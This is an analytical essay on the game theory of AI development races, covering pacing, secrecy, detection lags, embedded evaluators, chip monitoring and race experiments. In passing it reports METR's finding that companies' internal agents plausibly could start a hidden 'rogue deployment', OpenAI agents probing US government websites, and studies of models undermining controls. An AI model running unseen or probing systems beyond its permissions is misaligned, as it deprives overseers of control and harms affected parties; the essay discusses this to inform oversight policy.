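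Profits may also depend on more than capability. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which customers and recruits reward careful companies and rivals copy them. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in such practices. This is a second way for self-interest to produce caution, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

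There is some evidence on how much delay hurts a developer. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its September pause hurt it competitively, and it called for common standards so that companies that take more time for safety don't fall behind. Investors seemed less worried when Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, although index funds had to buy the stock the same day, and Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October.

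The race in the model has no finishing line, which favors restraint. A firm that speeds up gains a lead, but its rival responds, and both live with the consequences for as long as they survive. If the first developer to reach some level of capability could shut its rivals out for good, none of them could retaliate, and the threat of renewed racing would deter developers only while that level was still far off.

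Pacing isn't always the most profitable form of cooperation either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. Trust between firms could therefore lead them to take more risk.

Finally, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose that in the example one firm estimates a constant hazard of 0.9, or 9% a year, and the other 0.4, or 4% a year. The optimist values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races whatever its rival does. If the firms start level, the pessimist can't make the frontier safer by slowing down, because the optimist would become the leader and alone determine the danger. So the pessimist races too, as in the two-developer game, although by its own estimate both firms would be better off pacing.

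## What developers and states do not know about each other

The two firms in that example disagree about the hazard, but each can see how capable the other is and how fast it is moving. Real developers know much less than this about one another, and less than countries know about one another's emissions.

### Open emissions and closed laboratories

A country can't burn much coal in secret. Industrialized countries report their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations every year, and analysts compare the reports with figures on how much fuel each country produces and trades. Satellites also measure carbon dioxide and methane in the air. In 2015 China published statistics showing that in some years it had burned up to 17% more coal than it had reported, but even an error of that size leaves everyone with a fairly good idea of who emits how much. Countries also share one body of science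 in the assessments of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

With AI, whoever holds a model also holds most of the facts about it:

| | Public | Private | What outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How released models perform | How models in training or internal use perform | A rough ceiling, from chips, data centers and electricity |
| Safety | Published research and reports on released models | Failed safeguards and tests nobody ran | A little, by trying to break released models |
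| Incidents | What the developer discloses | Trouble inside the company's own systems | Break-ins, if the victim traces them |
| Plans | Announced pauses and release dates | Training schedules | Hints from hiring and chip orders |

Developers use their best models before anyone else can. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally. METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing about it.

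The assessment ended in mid-March and METR published the report in May, so rivals and governments read about the models two months late. They also read an edited version. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say over the use of unpublished evidence. METR states that, apart from exceptions it marks, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. Still, the four companies did not give one another the access to their models that they gave METR.

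Developers sometimes choose to reveal what they have. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Mathematicians could check the proofs, but rivals couldn't test what else the model could do. In other cases the news comes out late or through the press. The public learned only in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and it learned from a newspaper about GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble in internal tests.

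### Hidden safety work and hidden intentions

A developer may not know its rival's capability, safety effort, intentions, or evidence about where the danger point lies. Each kind of ignorance affects the developer's choices differently.

Not knowing how careful a rival is doesn't by itself make a developer race. In the two-developer game, the payoffs depend only on the average risk a developer expects from its rival's system, so a risk that is equally likely to be 10% or 30% is no worse than a certain 20%. The harm comes when each developer assumes its own system is the safer one, as in the earlier example.

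Secrecy also removes a reward for being careful. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and your rival thinks its own system carries a 20% risk of doom. If it puts the risk from your system at 25%, it must be at least 50% sure that you will pause before it will pause too. If it saw you cut that risk to 10%, it would need to be only 29% sure. If it can't see the cut, your extra safety work doesn't make it more willing to pause.

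Two developers that would both rather pause may still race if they doubt each other's intentions. In the same game with both risks at 20%, each developer will pause only if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will build no matter what, neither can be more than 40% sure that the other will pause, so both build. Public statements don't help much, because a developer that intends to race also has reason to say it would prefer to slow down.

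### Private evidence about the danger point

In the climate experiments, players are equally ignorant of the threshold, and they all know this. But an AI developer whose model behaves dangerously in a test learns something about the danger threshold that its rivals don't know.

The two-player prisoner's dilemma from the beginning shows what such private knowledge can do. Each player had €10, and each €4 payment removed half of the danger of losing €6. One can read this as saying that one payment is enough half the time, and that it takes two the other half. Now let one or both players find out which it is. These outcomes follow from the rules of the game:

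| Who knows how many payments it takes | What the players do | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both keep their money | €4 each |
| Both | Both pay if it takes two, one pays if it takes one | €7 each, if they take turns |
| Only you | The other player always pays, and you pay only if it takes two | €8 for you, €6 for the other player |

The lower two rows show the best of several equilibria. In the bottom row, the informed player pays only if two payments are needed, so the uninformed player pays because its payment is decisive either way. Both players can therefore benefit when only one of them is informed, as long as the other knows who is informed and what that player will do.

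You can gain by misleading the other player about how many payments are needed. When one payment is enough, you earn €10 if the other player makes it and €6 if you do. If the other player relied on your word, you would therefore always claim that two are needed. A developer with private evidence that the danger point is far away has a similar reason to warn its rivals and carry on itself. This makes a sincere warning hard to tell from a self-serving one, which is why Amodei's call for a slower pace met with suspicion.

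Fernández Domingos and colleagues ask what happens if players have to pay for the information. They show that it is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing. In the game above, if the other player always contributes, an uninformed player does best to keep its money and earn €7 on average. Knowing the threshold raises the average to €8, so the information is worth €1, less than the €4 cost of contributing. In their simulations, information helps groups avoid disaster when it is cheap but makes failure more likely when it is expensive. If buyers share what they learn, cooperation starts at lower levels of risk, and above that level buyers earn more than players who use the information without buying it. False information does a lot of damage, especially when it comes from well-connected members of a network.

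The simulated players copy strategies that have done well, but AI companies may not behave that way. However, Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment with real people by Xu and Stangenberg (2025), in which players could buy exact private information about an uncertain threshold. Groups provided more when they could buy this information, and more still when players could see who had bought it. If that carries over to AI, it may help to know which developers have run a serious safety test, even if the results stay private.

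Whether knowing the risk increases cooperation also depends on how much risk the informed players tolerate. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models players who pay to learn how likely disaster is if the group fails, and who contribute only if that risk is above the level they tolerate. Compared with a population where nobody can learn the risk, there is more cooperation if these players tolerate little risk and less if they tolerate a lot. So a developer's knowledge of a danger that its rivals can't see helps, provided that the developer would slow down for a modest risk.

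Players in these games pay a small fee to learn the truth, which doesn't bring them any closer to the threshold. But some of what AI developers need to know only shows up in more capable models, so the developer with the best evidence about where the threshold lies may also be the closest to crossing it.

### The risk of knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that an AI race can become more dangerous as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In its model, enmity determines how careful the leader is.

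There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity. If μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

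The winner's safety, which can't exceed 1, depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second-best team. The risks follow from the paper's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

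When two teams know nothing and one lowers its safety from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. With e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the extra chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by half a point. But the team now has a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. It gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay fully safe.

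A team that knows only its own capability weighs its chance of winning against safety, and its choice depends on how strong it is. A strong team has a lot to lose by cutting safety because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk because it will probably lose.

If both know everything, suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It is better off losing if

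s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, which is 10% when its lead Δ is 0.1 and e = 1.

Three pairs of teams show where the danger comes from:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the middle race becomes safe, because the weaker team sees it has no chance and the leader has no need to rush, but the top race becomes far more dangerous. When capabilities are private, a race is very risky only if every team is weak, since a strong team would win and be careful. When they are public, a race is risky whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. As μ grows, risk falls in proportion to 1/μ when capabilities are public, but to 1/μⁿ when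 they are private.

In the climate game, a player has the strongest reason to contribute when it learns that its contribution is decisive, whereas a team in the AI race has the strongest reason to cut its safety when it learns that a small change in its score would decide the outcome.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can reduce the risk when capabilities are private. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams and μ = 2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33% to 19% when capabilities are private and from 42% to 23% when they are public.

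Developers in 2026 have a good idea of their own capability, so the relevant comparison is between private knowledge, where each developer knows only its own capability, and public knowledge, where each also knows its rivals'. In this model, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge when enmity is at its maximum, but it can be safer when enmity is lower and μ is small.

### When openness makes the race safer

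In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They study two states with performance levels k₁ and k₂, which are capability minus safety as before, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

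The number m measures how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning the race. A state that gains a lead of 0.1, for example by cutting its safety by ten percentage points, wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version.

When states know only their own capability, or not even that, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless the risk is zero. When all capabilities are public, a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided mostly by luck. A race in which states know no capabilities, including their own, is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own.

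In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. This threshold would be different for other values of μ and enmity.

In a fully decisive race, the condition can be written down exactly. If μ is at least 1 + e, making capabilities public raises the risk when

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e).

The published version of this inequality has (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)², but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams give the square. If μ is smaller than 1 + e, a slightly different formula applies. Together they put the limits here:

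| Enmity | Public knowledge raises the risk if μ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Revealing capabilities does harm in most fully decisive races between bitter rivals. Between friendlier rivals, it does harm only when capability matters much more than safety shortcuts. For an enmity of 0.9, the simulated example is almost exactly at the point where revealing capabilities starts to do harm, so in a fully decisive race its risk is about 49% whether or not they are revealed. In this example, openness is noticeably worse only when the race is decisive but luck still plays some part.

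As a race becomes less decisive, the weaker state wins more often, which raises the risk because that state usually takes less care. But cutting safety also improves a state's odds by less, so both states take more care. Evenly matched states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly. In the model, their safety is 2/(m·e), up to a maximum of 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race and e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, safety is 22% when m is 10, 44% when m is 5 and 100% when m is 2. States that don't know how close they are adjust more slowly because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome.

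Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with arms races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proof, and the US Air Force overestimated how many missiles they had. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the real gap might have prevented that buildup. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the Americans sped up their program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and the missile race was largely about numbers of weapons rather than safety shortcuts.

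The model can also be applied to races in which the loser's safety counts. If half of the overall safety comes from the loser, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. When neither knows anything about capabilities and enmity is 0.9, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety counted, unless it would have been fully safe anyway. The risk also rises when knowledge of capabilities is public or private.

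Nobody has measured the decisiveness of competition over frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Training ever larger models along familiar lines looks more like refinement, while building a system that has to invent new methods looks more like searching. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and they know this because they publish test scores with their releases. If small leads are decisive, these developers are in the position of the teams at 1.8 and 1.7. If followers can keep catching up, as they have so far, openness is less dangerous.

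### When developers can learn and stop

In both models, the teams choose their safety level once and then race to the end. They cannot pause or drop out, and their capabilities never change. These assumptions explain some of the bleak results.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small lead is dangerous because a leader that learns its rival is close cuts its safety. Fudenberg and Koh's leader slows down only when its lead is small, so learning this makes it more willing to slow down. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a leader doesn't lose everything by letting its rival catch up.

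The result about the loser's safety also changes if a developer can hold back. In the two-developer game, when both systems were dangerous and the risk was high enough, each developer had reason to stay out whatever its rival did. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some states would stay out if they could, as most have done with nuclear weapons, but the states in their model have to compete and can respond to the extra danger only by choosing how careful to be.

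The models also leave out learning. A developer updates its view of its rivals with each release, and sometimes learns things that would have changed its earlier decisions. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Decisiveness can also change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their findings on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of how to build a bomb, and secrecy and spending had increased. If AI follows a similar course, sharing information about capabilities would reduce the risk at first and could raise it later.

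The teams also do not choose what to reveal. A team with a capability of 1.8 would want a rival at 0.4 to know its capability, but not a rival at 1.7. When each team knows only its own capability, it can't tell which rival it faces.

The models leave out agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping capabilities secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, but they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of renewed racing can keep firms to a slower pace, and secrecy would weaken that threat.

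## Late detection and distrust

Secrecy does less harm in climate policy than in AI, partly because finding out a year late makes little difference. Suppose China emitted 10% more carbon dioxide in one year than it reported, or about 1.2 billion extra tonnes. By the UN climate panel's central estimate, a trillion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, so the hidden emissions would add about 0.0005°C. Other countries could respond when they found out, and their response would be nearly as effective as it would have been a year earlier. The delay would matter much more if the world were already very close to a tipping point.

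A developer that speeds up in secret has a lead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but if both move at full speed, the lead stays.

### The longest tolerable lag

Fudenberg and Koh examine how much late detection weakens the threat of renewed racing by adding a delay to their model of two firms that can race or pace. Each firm now keeps a new AI system in-house for a fixed time L before releasing it. Until release, the system earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival, so L is the detection lag.

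A firm that breaks away from pacing moves at full speed while its unsuspecting rival stays at the speed of safety, g. If the rival notices after a lag L, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and L = 0.2, the lead is 0.1, which in the paper's example gives the firm about 10% more profit than an even race for as long as both survive.

The longest lag at which pacing holds, L*, is the one that makes breaking away exactly as profitable as pacing. Take the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, but let the hazard be a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the safety level. Until the rival notices, the firm's own progress adds 2 to the growth rate of its expected discounted profit. The rival's pacing takes away 0.5, discounting takes away 3 and the hazard takes away λ, so the profit shrinks at a rate of 1.5 + λ. Once the rival races too, it shrinks at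 2 + λ. Adding up the two periods, and writing k for 1.5 + λ, breaking away is worth

B(L) = 1/k − 0.5·e^(−kL) / [k(k + 0.5)].

Pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Setting the two equal gives

L* = −ln[2(k + 0.5)(1 − 0.4k)] / k.

At a hazard of 0.9, k is 2.4, the expression in square brackets is 0.232, and L* is 1.46/2.4, or about 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh don't report the lags below, which come from putting these numbers into their formula.

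| Hazard | Longest lag, in the model's time units | If a unit is ten years | If a unit is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 years | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 years | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years | 7.3 months |

Pacing can survive slower detection when the danger is greater, because a firm that races in secret still faces the hazard, which reduces its gain. At a danger level of 0.9, breaking away would earn only about 4% more than pacing even if the rival never noticed. From 1.0 upward it would earn nothing extra, so pacing can survive any lag. The longest lag it can survive, L*, falls to zero at 0.5, the lower cutoff.

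The last column is probably closer to AI than the ten-year version, in which profits grow by only 10% a year when both firms race. But it also assumes that firms discount future profits at 300% a year, which is implausibly high. If they discounted at half that rate, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.7 would rise from 2.4 months to about 5.6 months.

A short detection lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag. The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, given METR's findings on agents inside the companies. If hidden models are dangerous, a secret race is less tempting because the developer takes on the risk before it gains anything, but its rival is exposed to a danger it can't see.

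### Firms that can only stop for good

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) had studied firms that can't change speed. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. Pushing the frontier forward creates the danger, as if disaster struck when the frontier crossed an unknown threshold. This makes it the model of AI competition closest to Barrett and Dannenberg's spinning wheel, although nobody pays into a fund and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built.

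A firm gains by continuing as long as a little more capability raises its profit by a larger percentage than the hazard takes away. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to set limits on how far the frontier can go. The lower limit is where a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it always wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it would gain by continuing, so when even that firm wants to stop, the danger outweighs the added profit.

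If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the frontier ends up between these limits in every equilibrium. At the upper limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

The gap between the limits can be large. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by making its product more valuable, and by up to another 0.5 by increasing its market share. By the paper's formulas, the monopolist stops at a capability of about 1.9, and the chance of disaster by that point is 44%. At the upper limit, about 3.5, it is 78%. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, rivalry this mild takes both firms to the upper limit, even though neither can hide anything.

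These limits hold only if the danger ends when development stops. If the risk of a given frontier persists after firms stop, as in the model of pacing, stopping only keeps the risk from rising further. In the example, a firm that is level with its rival would then never find it worthwhile to stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms already living with a severe risk have little future profit left to protect.

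### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates.

Their example has a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Measured against a firm's current profit, the value of each outcome is:

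- **Both stop now:** 10
- **Both race forever:** 1.18
- **You stop and your rival never does:** 0.74

Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (r·α),

which is 15 time units here. In that equilibrium, disaster is certain. With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. A lag of 15 is very long when the hazard is 1, because the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before disaster does. Stopping first is still worth the gamble at that point, since stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. As with L*, greater danger makes a longer lag tolerable and impatience makes it less so.

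When news travels faster, each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm can pull ahead until it learns that the other has stopped. Both therefore continue past the point where they should have stopped. If detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection lag.

### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

All this assumes that both firms are rational and know it. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a "crazy" rival that never stops. A developer convinced that the danger is negligible would behave the same way.

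Two decisions now depend on trust, meaning the probability that the rival is rational. One is whether to stop immediately when a rational rival is expected to do the same. The other, which is harder, is whether to stop first against a rival that will stop only when it hears the news. In the example, with an average lag of 2, trust falls into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
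|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms stop at once, or nobody ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms can stop at once, and two of them are unlikely to race forever if trust is well above 17.4% |

At 50% trust, for example, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These trust levels are low because stopping together is worth much more than racing in this example. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.6, the zones would begin at about 64% and 90%.

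One would expect faster detection to make up for a lack of trust, but at first it can do the opposite. Here are your expected payoffs in the original example when the chance that your rival is rational is 8.3%:

| Average detection lag | Stop now, when a rational rival does too | Race until you hear that it has stopped | Stop first, when a rational rival is waiting for news | Race forever, when your rival does too |
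|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 1/4 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The 1.51 is 8.3% of 10 plus 91.7% of 0.74. At a lag of 4, stopping now beats waiting for news, so two rational firms can stop together. At a lag of 1, each firm does better to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, so the joint stop collapses. Stopping first is worth 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing forever, so both firms race forever. At a lag of 0.25, the rival learns of a stop so quickly that stopping first beats racing forever, and a rational rival will follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, stopping together fails once the lag drops below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile below about 0.56.

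When detection lags by a quarter, the formula puts the chance that two rational firms race forever at up to 56%. Instant detection lowers that limit only to 30%, while raising trust to 50% without shortening the lag lowers it to less than 1%.

The warning applies most to a permanent halt. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting could support an earlier stop. The pauses of 2026 were all temporary. A developer that pauses and then learns that its rival hasn't can resume, so it has less need for proof beforehand. In their other model, by contrast, faster news of a rival speeding up only makes pacing easier.

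### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the detection lag with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators.

Anthropic has gone further so far. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need its approval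 to publish.

OpenAI began with narrower pilots on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce and Goodfire will examine its alignment tests and the inner workings of its models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavorable.

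thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to some staff, and have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge.

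Neither arrangement is designed to tell a rival how fast a developer is moving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about compute and training is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see that information instead and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. So the companies are trying to prevent the flow of information that would shorten the detection lag.

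Developers might not have to give up their secrets. For the threat of renewed racing to work, a rival only needs to know whether a developer has kept to the agreed pace, which an evaluator could confirm in one sentence. That would require an agreed pace, which doesn't exist yet, and a way to measure it, which is hard even with inside information. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report with access to unpublished evidence and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

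The rival also has to believe the evaluator's findings. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

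Admitting evaluators from METR makes it harder for Anthropic to speed up unseen. This should reassure OpenAI, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from it. METR works with both companies and could in principle compare them, although its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. No Chinese developer has joined these arrangements.

### What counting chips can show

Monitoring compute depends less on a developer's cooperation. Frontier training needs many chips, so chip sales records, satellite images of data centers and power use can give a rough upper limit on what a developer could train. They can also give early warning, since a data center takes many months to build.

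Chip purchases and power use are much better evidence of how many chips a developer has than of what the chips are doing. A developer can move chips from serving customers to training without buying more or using noticeably more power. Developers in the takeoff model do this when they have to spend more on safety, and someone counting chips from outside would miss it. Outsiders would also have trouble confirming a pause in training, because the data centers would stay busy serving customers.

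Chip logs could show how many chips were working together on a large training run. But developers or data center owners would have to allow access to the logs, and monitoring across the Pacific would require governments to agree as well. A developer could also split its work among smaller runs or rent chips abroad through intermediaries. And the logs wouldn't show how much better the new model was, since improved training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of chips.

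Fuel statistics are a better guide to emissions than chip counts are to AI capability, because a tonne of a given type of coal releases nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide in any power station. The ratio of capability to chips is not fixed, and it changes fastest when a developer finds a better method and keeps it secret.

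## How people and language models play race games in experiments

Models of secrecy and late detection calculate what rational players would do. In the climate experiments, people often behaved differently, for example by contributing when a rational player would keep the money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race game to see how they behave.

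### A race for £2

Two players each take the role of a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Players also earn points in each round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

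The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and the companies split the prize if they tie.

Unsafe choices create a risk for the company that makes them. At the end, the winner loses everything it earned in the race, including the prize, with probability

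maximum risk × (unsafe choices / all choices).

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. At 60%, a winner that played unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its points and faced no risk, and tied players each faced their own risk.

### One round and the whole race

In a single round, a player earns more by playing unsafe whatever the rival does, as with defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. But two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players only 1, so the players have no reason to want an agreement to play safe. Game theorists call this a deadlock game.

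The setback risk changes this over the whole race. These are a player's average earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You always play safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| You always play unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| You always play unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| You always play unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

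Two safe players each earn 59, which is half the prize plus nine points. Two unsafe players each earn 68 if they avoid a setback, so on average they earn less than two safe players once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

Players can switch between safe and unsafe choices during the race. Against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback but raises average earnings from 59 to about 99. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to always play safe at any of the three risk levels, even though the table suggests that safe play is the best reply to a safe rival at 60% and 90%. The race is a social dilemma at those two levels, because both players would earn more by staying safe, but each gains by playing unsafe once.

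### When the evolutionary models predict unsafe play

The payoffs come from a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues built in *To regulate or not* (2019) to find out when an AI race needs regulation. Developers from a large population race in pairs. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last choice. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, so profitable strategies spread. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one and suffers a setback with probability p.

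The predictions depend on how far away the prize is. If it is close, it dwarfs what developers earn along the way, so the smaller earnings can be ignored. Set the prize at 1 and count earnings per unit of time. Two safe developers each earn 1/2. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each earns (1 − p)·s/2. Both are therefore better off being safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

To see which strategy spreads, suppose that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)·s against a safe rival and (1 − p)·s/2 against an unsafe one. Safe development spreads only if it earns more in total, which requires

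p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, as in the experiment, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and developers are better off. Between 33% and 78%, it spreads even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation.

When the prize is far away, the earnings from each round matter more. At a 60% risk, unsafe developers dominate a short race, but safe and copying developers take over in a long one. Han and colleagues even find that some long races have too much caution, and they recommend encouraging risk-taking in those. However, they measure welfare as the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

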